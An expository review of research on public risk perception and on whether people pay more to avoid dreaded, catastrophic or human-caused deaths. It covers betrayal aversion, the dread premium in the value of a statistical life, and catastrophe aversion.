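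Many experimenters have reproduced Ellsberg's result, but it depends heavily on people comparing the two bets. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people who priced both bets offered about $24 for the known urn and $15 for the unknown one, while people who saw only one bet offered about $18 for either. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin later found that the gap shrank but did not vanish when people judged the bets separately. This may partly explain why a new hazard looks worst when it is compared with a familiar one, as when a town chooses between a nuclear and a coal-fired power station.

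But Ellsberg's urns offer an even chance of a gain, while most hazards carry a small chance of a loss. In a 2018 study, Martin Kocher and two colleagues tested more than 500 people on gains and losses at various odds. They found reliable ambiguity aversion only for moderately likely gains, as in Ellsberg's problem. In other cases, people were often indifferent to unknown odds or even preferred them. A general dislike of unknown odds is therefore a weak explanation for the fear of new technologies.

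In a 1990 experiment, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described a vaccine that could kill a child, though much less often than the disease would, and many people were reluctant to use it. Reluctance grew when the description added that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine and that no test could identify them, even though the overall chance of death was the same. For example, if a vaccine kills 1 in 100 children in a group that contains 1 child in 100, a child whose group is unknown has a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from it (1/100 × 1/100). When Ritov and Baron applied the risk group to the disease instead, so that only some children could die of it, reluctance did not change. Missing information about a risk seems to matter more when the risk comes from something people would choose to do than from something already happening.

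### Human causes and lack of control

In four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014, *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*) found that people judged the same outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had similarly found that people reported being more upset by environmental emergencies with a human cause.

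Whether this is a mistake depends on how people understood the question. The birds die in both cases, but an oil spill also involves someone's carelessness, and people who call it worse may be judging that too. This would fit Friedman's finding that unfairness to victims predicts spending priorities better than the number of deaths does. Blame also has practical uses, since a fine can make a shipping company more careful but has no effect on a storm.

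Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and people still rated nuclear power more negatively. They attribute this to people's existing feelings about each technology, which they think affected how people interpreted the new information. That is plausible, but prior beliefs could also explain the result. Someone who already had reasons to think nuclear power more dangerous could sensibly remain more worried than someone else who read the same information.

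The effect of control is harder to isolate, because people who control a hazard can often reduce it. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers and later asked what price they would accept for them. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while those whose ticket was chosen for them wanted $1.96. Langer called this an illusion of control. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski and two colleagues published 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people that cast doubt on it. Choosing rarely made people feel luckier unless it improved their odds, and the few exceptions came from people who already believed that some options were better than others.

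Evidence from driving is more relevant to everyday hazards. In the late 1990s, Mark Horswill and Frank McKenna showed people films of driving and asked some to imagine they were driving and others to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose to take more risk. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a driver can brake and a passenger can't. The public has almost no control over a reactor or a chemical plant, and neither do most people who work there, so lack of control would increase concern about these hazards even if the technology were old.

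### Betrayal by something meant to protect

In 2003 the decision researchers Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, a driver of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. In the second car the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the force of the airbag opening would kill the driver. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second, so these participants accepted 99 extra deaths to avoid one caused by an airbag. Another group, choosing between a 2 per cent and a 1.01 per cent risk with no mention of airbags, preferred the lower risk, so the first group had not misread the numbers. Scenarios with vaccines and smoke alarms gave similar results.

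Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion. Their paper *Safety First* (2011) reports five further studies in which people chose the safer option more often when something weakened their emotional response. This happened when the product was paired with positive images, when the risks were shown as pictures, when people chose for somebody else, and when the product failed to act rather than actively causing the harm.

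The vaccine result has some later support. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment with 888 Americans in March 2021, a few months after the first Covid-19 vaccines became available. More than a third of participants were averse to betrayal, which lowered vaccine acceptance by 8 to 26 per cent. Standard questionnaires on vaccine hesitancy did not detect this aversion.

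Other research tests betrayal by people, which is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. In a trust game, a first player can end the game with 10 dollars each or trust a second player, who can then share the gains fairly or take advantage. In a matching game, a random draw with the same odds replaces the second player. Researchers ask first players for the lowest chance of a fair outcome at which they would take the gamble. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) compared the two games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. They found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when another person decided the outcome than when chance did.

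These averages hide large differences between people. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015), 56 students played both games. On average, they wanted a 53.5 per cent chance of a fair outcome from a person and 49.4 per cent from the draw. About 45 per cent wanted better odds from the person, 32 per cent wanted better odds from the draw, and the rest treated the games alike. The exact shares are uncertain with so few students, but betrayal aversion looks like a strong trait in a large minority, as the vaccine study also suggests.

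In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defended choosing the riskier car, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had described as a moral rule of thumb misfiring. Koehler and Gershoff agreed that people use such rules but thought that avoiding betrayal by a safety product may be reasonable. The defence is strongest where someone can break trust or be punished for breaking it, as with a babysitter or a manufacturer that hid a defect. It is weak for an airbag with published odds, where following the rule makes people more likely to die.

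### How a society enlarges or shrinks a reaction

Laboratory choices leave out the newspapers, officials and neighbours from whom people learn about most hazards. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for these influences. It borrowed "amplification" from communications theory, where the word covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. In this framework, scientists, the press, public agencies, activists and friends first pass on information about an event, each dropping some parts and stressing others. People and institutions then respond, for example with protests, boycotts or new rules, and people also hear about and react to the effects of those responses.

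Kasperson and colleagues expect a reaction to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree in public, when the story is dramatic, and when it evokes strong symbols, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had all of these. At the time, the press reported that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. The radioactive release probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation and more public opposition to the whole industry. Some of the response may have added danger, because nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, and these are the riskiest phases of operation.

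The effects can spread to firms that had no part in the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or in the 1980s, French makers of the cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

The public can also react too little to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues cite radon in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxin, a potent carcinogen found in peanut butter. All are well documented, but none provoked much alarm. Experts and agencies also influence which risks get attention. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was under pressure over contaminated food and water, so it studied the fumigant ethylene dibromide mainly there, though it knew that leaded petrol was also releasing the chemical into the air. As a result, the press and politicians heard about the cancer risk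 from food and water but not from the air.

The framework organises case studies well, but it explains less than it seems to. Almost any public reaction can be made to fit it afterwards, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it could predict which hazards would provoke a large reaction. They also deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, so it is hard to say how much a given reaction has been amplified. Part of their funding came from Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office, a state agency that opposed a federal plan to bury nuclear waste in the state and had an interest in showing that public alarm does real harm.

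### When a strong reaction is sound inference

One part of the framework, signal value, has firmer logic behind it. In "Perception of Risk", Slovic argued that people treat an accident as evidence about what may happen next, and that some events reveal more than others. A train crash that kills many people may cause little concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can alarm a whole country, because it suggests that the people in charge do not understand or control the system. Kasperson and colleagues extend the idea to events that harm nobody, such as a regulator resigning on grounds of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something. Even an official statement that a contaminant poses a tiny risk compared with other risks can suggest that the officials do not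 care about the people exposed.

A made-up illustration shows why a strong reaction can be right. Suppose an old hazard has caused 100 deaths in 10 million uses, or 1 in 100,000. A new technology has no record, but engineers guess that its rate is also 1 in 100,000, and their evidence is worth only about 10,000 uses. At that rate, 10,000 uses would be expected to cause a tenth of a death, so the guess counts as 0.1 deaths in 10,000 uses. Now each hazard causes one death in its next 1,000 uses. Adding the new evidence to the old gives:

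- Old hazard: (100 + 1) ÷ (10,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 1.01 in 100,000, a rise of about 1 per cent.
- New hazard: (0.1 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 1,000) = 10 in 100,000, a tenfold rise.

Someone who is alarmed by a death from a new hazard but not by one from an old hazard is reasoning correctly, because the death raises the estimated risk of the new hazard much more. Use without deaths also changes the new hazard's estimate more. If the next 1,000 uses of each cause no deaths, the estimate falls by 9 per cent for the new hazard and by only 0.01 per cent for the old one.

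Before the accident, however, the two estimates were identical, so this argument gives no reason to expect more deaths from the new technology. The difference is that the estimate for the new technology could be much further from the truth. Under the usual model for this kind of updating, a gamma distribution, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that the new hazard's true rate is at least ten times the estimate, and practically no such chance for the old one. This is a good reason to try a new technology on a small scale before millions of people use it. The uncertainty can even favour the new option, because people can drop a technology that turns out badly and keep one that turns out better than expected.

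The tenfold jump also depends on how little the engineers knew. If their evidence had been worth a million uses, one death would raise the estimate by only about 10 per cent. Many disputes between experts and the public arise because experts trust their calculations more than outsiders do. Sometimes the outsiders' doubts are reasonable. A US government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted four years later, when American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. At 400 reactor-years, the study's figure implies about a 2 per cent chance of at least one melt (400 ÷ 20,000). The industry may have been unlucky, but the public had good reason to suspect that the study was too optimistic, even though the accident probably killed nobody.

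This defence works only when probabilities are uncertain and people can learn more about them from events. Ellsberg's problem has unknown odds, but there is only one draw, so nothing learned from it can be used, and both urns offer the same even chance to someone with no reason to favour a colour. In Ritov and Baron's vaccine problem, nobody could find out which children were in the risk group, and the overall risk was the same either way. The defence fails completely when the probabilities are equal and well known. Learning cannot explain why birds that die in an oil spill count for more than birds that die from a natural cause, or why people reject the safer car when they know the odds for both. Anyone defending those choices has to appeal to something other than the chance of harm, such as blame, fairness or the value of trust, and then say how many extra deaths it is worth.

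## Will people pay more to avoid a dreaded death?

Economists have tried to measure the dread premium, which is the extra amount people will pay to avoid a dreaded kind of death rather than an equally likely ordinary one. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total a group will pay to prevent one expected death, so a dread premium of 50 per cent means the VSL is 50 per cent higher for the dreaded cause. The dreaded death in these studies is usually cancer, and the ordinary one is usually a road crash. This research rarely covers new technologies, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

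### Three ways to price a kind of death

The simplest method is to ask people. Researchers describe a safety measure, say how much it would cut people's risk, and ask the most they would pay for it. They calculate a VSL from the answers, then repeat the question for another cause of death to see whether there is a premium.

The main weakness of this method is that people's answers vary too little with the size of the risk reduction. In theory, doubling a small risk reduction should almost double what people pay for it. Olofsson, Gerdtham and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life*, tested this on 500 Swedes aged 50 to 74. Everyone imagined a prevention package that would lower their chance of dying from five causes over ten years, by 50 in 100,000 for one group and 25 in 100,000 for the other. The first group would pay 1,630 kronor a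 year on average and the second 1,279, so twice the protection was worth only 27 per cent more. The VSL was about 33 million kronor in the first group (1,630 × 10 ÷ 0.0005) and 51 million in the second (1,279 × 10 ÷ 0.00025). Halving the risk reduction therefore raised the VSL by more than half, as much as many of the premiums researchers are looking for.

A second method leaves money out and asks people which of two risks they would rather see rise. The researcher then enlarges that rise until they switch to the other. Suppose someone finds an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer exactly as bad as an extra 2 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road. If C and R are the losses from a cancer death and a road death, then C = 2R, so the cancer death is twice as bad. The person's money is worth the same either way, so the VSL for cancer is also twice as high. This method gives only ratios,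 so researchers must take the VSL for road deaths from elsewhere.

The third method uses wages. If one job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and pays 800 dollars more than an otherwise similar job, the workers who take it have a VSL of about 8 million dollars. Real studies compare many workers and try to allow for other differences, such as the risk of injury. The money is real, but the deaths are mostly accidents at work, so wages are little help in measuring how people value avoiding terrorism or a cancer twenty years away. House prices near environmental hazards provide some of the missing evidence. McDonald, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions*, cite three such studies and see no evidence in them that people value avoiding a delayed cancer more than an immediate road death.

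### Is dying of cancer worse than dying in a crash?

In 1985 Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues published the first British survey of this kind. They asked people how much they would contribute towards saving 100 people from dying of cancer, of heart disease or in motor accidents. About three-quarters chose cancer, and the answers implied that respondents valued preventing a cancer death almost twice as much as preventing a road death. But the question was about other people's lives, and the answers could not show whether respondents feared cancer itself, the long illness or something else. The survey is also a weak guide to rules on carcinogens, because those rules typically prevent deaths many years after they take effect.

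McDonald, Jones-Lee and colleagues tried to separate these influences. They asked 157 residents of Newcastle upon Tyne to compare pairs of risks, each starting at 1,000 in 60 million, close to Britain's real risk of dying on the road. By default, the cancer death followed a year of illness, and the road death came within minutes or hours of the accident. The table gives the average answers.

| First death | Second death | How many times worse the first seemed |
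|---|---|---|
| Cancer in 2 years | Road crash in 2 years | 9.3 |
| Cancer in 10 years | Road crash in 10 years | 9.8 |
| Cancer in 10 years, after 1–2 weeks' illness | Road crash in 10 years, after 1–2 weeks' illness | 0.9 |
| Cancer in 10 years | Road crash in 2 years | 0.8 |
| Cancer in 25 years | Road crash in 2 years | 0.3 |
| Cancer in 2 years | Cancer in 10 years | 22 |

The third row suggests that the word "cancer" adds nothing by itself. When both deaths followed the same short illness, people treated them alike, so the premium seems to come mostly from the time spent ill. Delay works in the other direction. To measure both effects, McDonald and colleagues assumed that

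cancer value ÷ road value = (1 + x) ÷ (1 + r)^n

where x is the premium for a cancer death at the same time as the road death, r is the yearly rate at which people discount later deaths, and n is how many years later the cancer death comes. In the fourth and fifth rows n is 8 and 23. Dividing one ratio by the other removes x and leaves (1 + r)^15 = 0.814 ÷ 0.280, so r is about 7.4 per cent. Putting that back into either equation gives a premium of about 43 per cent. On these figures the premium disappears once the cancer death comes about five years later than the road death (1.074^5 ≈ 1.43). Most cancers caused by work take between 5 and 25 years to produce symptoms.

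The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. When the same people compared a cancer death and a road death at the same time, they rated the cancer death more than nine times as bad, not 1.43 times. They also rated a cancer death in 2 years 22 times as bad as one in 10 years, while a discount rate of 7.4 per cent implies a factor of 1.8. People seem to react very strongly when a question varies a single feature, and much less when it varies two together. McDonald and colleagues also had to discard some extreme answers from people who would accept at least an even chance of dying from one cause to avoid an extra 50 in 60 million chance of dying from the other.

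Olofsson and colleagues compared more causes of death by asking their Swedish respondents how they would divide their payment among the causes. The ranges below cover two sizes of risk reduction, and questions about both reducing and eliminating each risk.

| Cause of death | Extra payment compared with a road death |
|---|---|
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease | 81–104% |
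| Pancreatic cancer | 43–76% |
| Sudden cardiac arrest | 49–65% |
| Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood plasma cells | 26–38% |

The two cancers carried a premium of 26 to 76 per cent over road deaths but none over cardiac arrest or ALS. Cardiac arrest kills as suddenly as a crash, so a long illness before death cannot explain why people would pay so much more to prevent it than a road death. Part of the answer may be that people put a low value on preventing road deaths. Respondents thought they had more control over their risk of a fatal crash than over any of the other four risks, and someone who trusts their own driving has less reason to buy protection. The drug company Janssen funded the study, and drug makers gain if health agencies put a higher value on preventing disease.

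The Swedes would pay more to prevent pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly, than to prevent myeloma, which is slower, while people in Newcastle wanted above all to avoid a long illness. The two results are compatible because McDonald and colleagues fixed the date of death in the Newcastle study, so a longer illness only meant fewer healthy years. Olofsson and colleagues did not fix it, so a slower disease could also mean living longer after diagnosis.

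Estimates from other countries vary widely. In a 2014 study, W. Kip Viscusi, Joel Huber and Jason Bell asked 3,430 Americans what they would pay for water treatment that reduced the risk of bladder cancer. After allowing for a ten-year delay, they found a VSL 21 per cent higher than the one for sudden accidents. Other American surveys have found anything from no premium to a threefold one. McDonald and colleagues suspect that these studies disagree because they described the illness and the delay differently, but that cannot be the whole explanation. One American study used the same method of comparing risks as the Newcastle study and found that people rated a cancer death after a 25-year delay 50 per cent worse than a road death, while people in Newcastle rated it less than a third as bad as a road death. A premium of 20 to 50 per cent for an equally immediate cancer death seems a fair reading,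 but it is very uncertain how quickly delay removes that premium.

### Rail crashes, fires and murder

Sudden deaths give a cleaner test of dread because no long illness precedes them. In 2002 Susan Chilton and colleagues reported that people in Britain put a lower value on preventing deaths in rail accidents and fires in public places than on preventing road deaths, although the first two seem more frightening.

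To find out why, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, paid for a further study of 157 people. *Dread risks* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes how the study separated dread from the size of the risk. Participants first compared pairs of accidents knowing only how likely each was to kill them, then compared the same risks with the causes named. The difference between the two sets of answers measures dread. For example, someone might rate an extra 10 in 50 million chance of dying in accident A as bad as the same extra chance of dying in accident B when neither is named. If, once they know the causes, they rate an extra 20 in 50 million for A as bad as 10 in 50 million for B, they dread B twice as much as A.

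The table shows average dread compared with dying as a pedestrian. Where there are two figures, they come from two groups of participants.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year per 50 million people | Dread compared with a pedestrian death |
|---|---|---|
| Rail accident | 40 | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.67 and 1.40 |
| Accident at a hazardous production plant | 250 | 1.53 |
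| Fire at home | 400 | 1.45 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1.00 |
| Accident in the home | 2,000 | 0.81 |

People dreaded murder more than any of these. The hazardous plant is the hazard on the list most like a nuclear power station, yet people dreaded dying there hardly more than dying in a car. The large figures for rail and public fires depend on the choice of average. Chilton and colleagues used the geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers. For rail, the median was 3.1, while the ordinary mean was 14,532 because a few people gave enormous answers.

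### How a low risk cancels dread

Chilton and colleagues conclude that people do dread some deaths more than others, but that a low chance of dying often cancels the effect of dread. Suppose unnamed accident A has a risk of 400 in 50 million a year and unnamed accident B a risk of 10 in 50 million. Participants had to let one of the risks rise by 10 in 50 million. Most chose B, and would have kept choosing it until its rise reached about 400, when its risk would match the 410 that A would otherwise reach. They were treating a rise of 400 in B as no worse than a rise of 10 in A, which implies that B's VSL is one-fortieth of A's. If participants learn that B is a rail crash, someone who dreads it twice as much as an unnamed accident will accept a rise of only 200. Dread doubles B's VSL, but it is still only a twentieth of A's.

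Of the 145 participants who gave usable answers, 112 used some version of this rule, which can increase a person's risk of dying. For example, accepting 200 extra chances in 50 million from B instead of 10 from A adds 3.8 micromorts a year (190 ÷ 50). Chilton and colleagues show that someone who cared only about survival, and dreaded both deaths equally, would switch almost as soon as the rise in B exceeded the rise in A. If the risks of A and B are p and q and A would rise by x, the equally bad rise in B is x(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p). With the numbers above, that is 10.0001, not 400. So the low baseline risk explains why people who dread rail crashes would pay little to prevent them, but it is a weak argument that preventing a rail death is worth less than preventing a road death. Participants seem to have confused the size of a problem with the value of preventing one death from it.

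The HSE programme nevertheless ended by supporting a single value. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) recommends using the road figure, then £1.38 million, for every accident it studied. A separate part of the programme asked people to choose, as citizens, which deaths the government should prevent first. They gave rail passengers clear priority over car drivers, but the questions described the drivers as responsible for their own deaths and the passengers as blameless. The researchers estimated from these answers that if other people had caused the drivers' deaths, preventing a rail death would be worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a road death. This agrees with Friedman's finding that unfairness to victims drives spending priorities. It also helps explain why people can rate a hazard as highly dreaded yet pay little extra to avoid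 it. They can consider blame and the scale of a disaster when rating a hazard, but mostly think about their own chance of dying when buying safety for themselves.

### Terrorism, natural disasters and new hazards

In 2009 Viscusi asked a national sample of Americans to choose between policies that prevented deaths from terrorism, natural disasters and traffic. Respondents valued preventing a terrorist death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster. Most Americans are far more likely to die in traffic than in an attack, so the lower personal risk may have offset a dread premium for terrorism. The gap between terrorism and natural disasters fits the evidence that people judge harm more severely when somebody caused it, though terrorists, unlike engineers, kill deliberately.

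There is almost no direct evidence on whether people will pay more to avoid deaths from technology. *Annexe 4* (2020), a review for the British government of how context affects the value of safety, cites only one study that compared technological with natural hazards. This was a 2008 conference paper by Bernd Rohrmann, who suggested that people judge technological hazards more harshly, possibly because they can blame someone. Researchers have studied accidents that kill many people at once more extensively, and the same review reports that most studies find no premium for preventing those deaths.

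Evidence on new diseases is a rough substitute for evidence on new technologies. A survey in Taiwan during the 2003 SARS outbreak found a much higher VSL than usual, which the researchers attributed to public alarm at the time. *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (OECD, 2025), which pools VSL studies from around the world, found no similar effect from Covid-19, either for deaths from infectious disease or in studies carried out during the pandemic. Alarm about a new hazard may temporarily raise what people will pay to avoid it, but there is too little evidence to estimate a lasting premium.

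### What governments do

The OECD's analysis is the broadest test of whether VSL should vary with the cause of death. Only cancer had a fairly consistent premium, of 1.6 to 2.1 million dollars. This is 23 to 29 per cent of the 7.1 million dollars the OECD recommends as the average VSL for its member countries, and close to the 21 per cent that Viscusi, Huber and Bell found. The VSLs for deaths from crime, transport, infectious disease, natural disasters and human-caused disasters such as nuclear accidents were not statistically significantly different from the VSL for accidents at work.

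For human-caused disasters, though, the data are consistent with either a large discount or a premium that would more than double the VSL. The OECD's simplest model estimated a premium of 2 million dollars over the VSL for accidents at work, with a margin of error from 4.5 million below that VSL to 8.6 million above it.

In *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, the OECD advises governments to adjust VSL for income but not for the type of risk. It rejects a cancer premium because cancers vary too much in severity and treatment for one figure to suit them all. It recommends adding the cost of treatment and hospital care separately, and accepts that national rules or good local studies may justify other adjustments.

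Official practice has mostly followed the same course, with cancer as the main exception. In 2001 the HSE adopted a VSL for cancer twice as high as the one for roads, and McDonald and colleagues still described this as its current recommendation in 2016. They found no support for the doubling in their own HSE-funded study. The European Commission recommended a cancer premium of 50 per cent in 2001. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested the same figure in 2010, but its 2016 review of VSL recommended no adjustment for type of risk. *Estimated Values of Avoiding Cancer Risks by Cancer Site and Population* (LaPenta, Masatsugu and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators normally apply the VSL to avoided deaths, while economists still debate whether to use a higher value for cancer.

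Governments can also give extra weight to preventing deaths from one cause without changing its VSL. In 2011 the British government set up a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that the body assessing treatments for the National Health Service had rejected or not yet reviewed. This in effect valued health gains for cancer patients more highly. *Annexe 4* reports a survey of British departments about valuing years of life, in which most wanted a figure that did not depend on the cause of death, or at least one that made its context clear. Some regarded any extra weight for particular causes as a political decision, to be made separately from the cost-benefit calculation.

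## Is one disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, so it gives 200 deaths in one explosion the same weight as 200 deaths in separate accidents. Rating studies suggest that the public would object to this, since catastrophic potential is part of dread risk. But when researchers ask people to choose between a possible disaster and the same expected number of scattered deaths, most choose to risk the disaster.

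### Equal deaths, unequal spread

Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare risks with the same expected number of deaths and call one more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. Formally, its expected harm must be at least as high as the other's under every scoring rule in which each further death adds at least as much harm as the one before. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic risk, and catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more catastrophic one. Someone who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral, as is any analysis that uses a single value of a statistical life (VSL).

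Their example is the US President and Vice President flying to the same event. Suppose each plane has a 1 per cent chance of crashing. If they fly together, there is a 1 per cent chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98 per cent chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01 per cent chance that both do. Expected deaths are 0.02 either way. A catastrophe-averse planner would send them separately, although this nearly doubles the chance that somebody dies.

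In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. Each score in the table is the number of deaths raised to a power, multiplied by the chance that they happen. For the giant disaster and a power of 1.2, the score is 0.000001 × 200,000,000^1.2 ≈ 9,100.

| Problem | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Score with power 1.2 | Score with power 0.8 |
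|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant disaster | 1 in a million | 200 million | 9,100 | 4 |
| Even gamble | 50% | 400 | 660 | 60 |
| Certain loss | 100% | 200 | 580 | 69 |

With a power of 1, all three problems score 200. Any power above 1 makes the giant disaster the worst problem, and any power below 1 makes it the least bad. Choosing the power means judging how losses add up. The giant disaster would kill a million times as many people as the certain loss. A power of 1.2 makes it about 16 million times as bad, while a power of 0.8 makes it only about 63,000 times as bad.

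Sunstein thought that the government should deal with the giant disaster first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. He feared that the government would in practice deal with it last, and he thought that people's neglect of unlikely disasters partly explained their lack of concern about global warming.

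### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results, published between 1981 and 2012, from surveys in which people acted as planners deciding about risks to others. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

In 1983 Baruch Fischhoff, who had led the 1978 rating study, asked people to choose between a certain loss of life and a gamble on a larger one. He varied the possible losses from 100 to 100,000 deaths and changed the odds to match. At least 70 per cent chose the gamble in every version. A year later, Slovic and two colleagues asked several hundred students which they would make rarer, accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70 per cent chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent.

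Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked 222 people this question about the London Underground. Only 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23 per cent wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

Blame may explain some of these answers. In a 2010 study of road safety, Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. Similarly, one crash on the Underground could be bad luck, while 25 fatal accidents suggest a badly run railway. From one set of choices about road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that the weight people give a crash rises with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so a crash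 that kills 100 people counts for about as much as 48 separate deaths.

The three studies that found aversion differ widely. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether a group of 100 should lose one as yet unknown member for certain, or whether each member should face a separate 1 in 100 chance of death. With separate risks there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Of 118 people, 100 approved of the certain loss. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks. A 1991 study of 22 senior French officials found strong aversion, perhaps because they were responsible for local safety.

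The other study, published by Itaoka and four colleagues in 2006, is the most relevant to new technology. It covered deaths from fossil fuels and nuclear power, and its participants focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill and gave little attention to how likely one was. Rheinberger and Treich think that dread and lack of control explain the difference from the road studies. If so, catastrophe aversion may exist mainly for hazards that people already dread. But one study is limited evidence for this, and opponents of nuclear power may have answered based on their opposition, regardless of the death toll.

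Counting results in this way is crude. A survey of 22 officials counts as much as one of several hundred students, and two of the thirteen results for acceptance are Rheinberger's own. All the choices were hypothetical, and most problems involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so "catastrophe" often means something like a plane crash. The researchers also usually told people to ignore costs, and few participants had ever had to think like a safety planner. Experiments with real money avoid the problem of hypothetical choices. In 2014 Friedl and two colleagues found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that might strike them alone than against one that would strike everybody together. People therefore seem to prefer losses that others suffer too, but losing money is very different from dying.

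### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told one group that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the first. They told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same options, each with 400 expected deaths, but 78 per cent of the second group chose the gamble. People therefore looked averse to catastrophe when the options were described as lives saved, and willing to risk it when they were described as deaths.

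This weakens the tally of 19 results, which may partly reflect how the questions were worded. Fischhoff worded his problems as losses because he thought that was the natural wording, and questions about accidents also tend to be about deaths.

Stating both the deaths and the lives saved reduces the effect. When James Druckman did this in 2001, 43 per cent chose the certain programme, compared with 68 per cent when he described only lives saved and 23 per cent when he described only deaths. David Mandel found in 2014 that the effect disappeared once the wording gave everyone's fate. He argued that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme look better than it is. If Druckman's 43 per cent is the best guide, people lean slightly towards the gamble, much less than the older studies imply.

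### Experiments since 2017

People might prefer the gamble because they care less about each further death, or because they give too little weight to the chance of the bad outcome. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* reports experiments on rescues from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea that help distinguish these explanations. People tended to choose the risky rescue. But when the researchers estimated how people weighed deaths and probabilities, most people gave each further death more weight than the last and gave too little weight to the chance of failure.

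The disease problem shows how this can happen. Suppose we score each outcome by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.1, so that a higher score is worse. The certain loss of 400 lives scores 728, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 scores 758 (2/3 × 600^1.1), so a catastrophe-averse person should take the certain loss. If the same person treats the two-thirds chance as 60 per cent, the gamble's score falls to about 680 and it looks better. Many people who seemed to accept catastrophes may therefore have been averse to them but too optimistic about the odds. This would support Sunstein's worry about neglected disasters.

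In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people what a decision-maker morally ought to do, because people may prefer one option but think another is right. In one problem, a ship's captain can either save 45 of 50 people for certain, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue with a 90 per cent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. In a second version, the certain rescue saves five people and the risky one has a 10 per cent chance of saving all 50. Other participants answered a matching problem about toxic gas in a factory.

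Participants could say that the certain option was required, that the risky one was required, or that either was permissible. For both the ship and the factory, the fewest participants said the certain option was required, and the odds made no clear difference. The differences in popularity among the three answers could be due to chance, and only 201 of 400 participants passed the attention check. Still, many participants thought either option was permissible, a view that earlier surveys could not detect if they made everyone choose one option.

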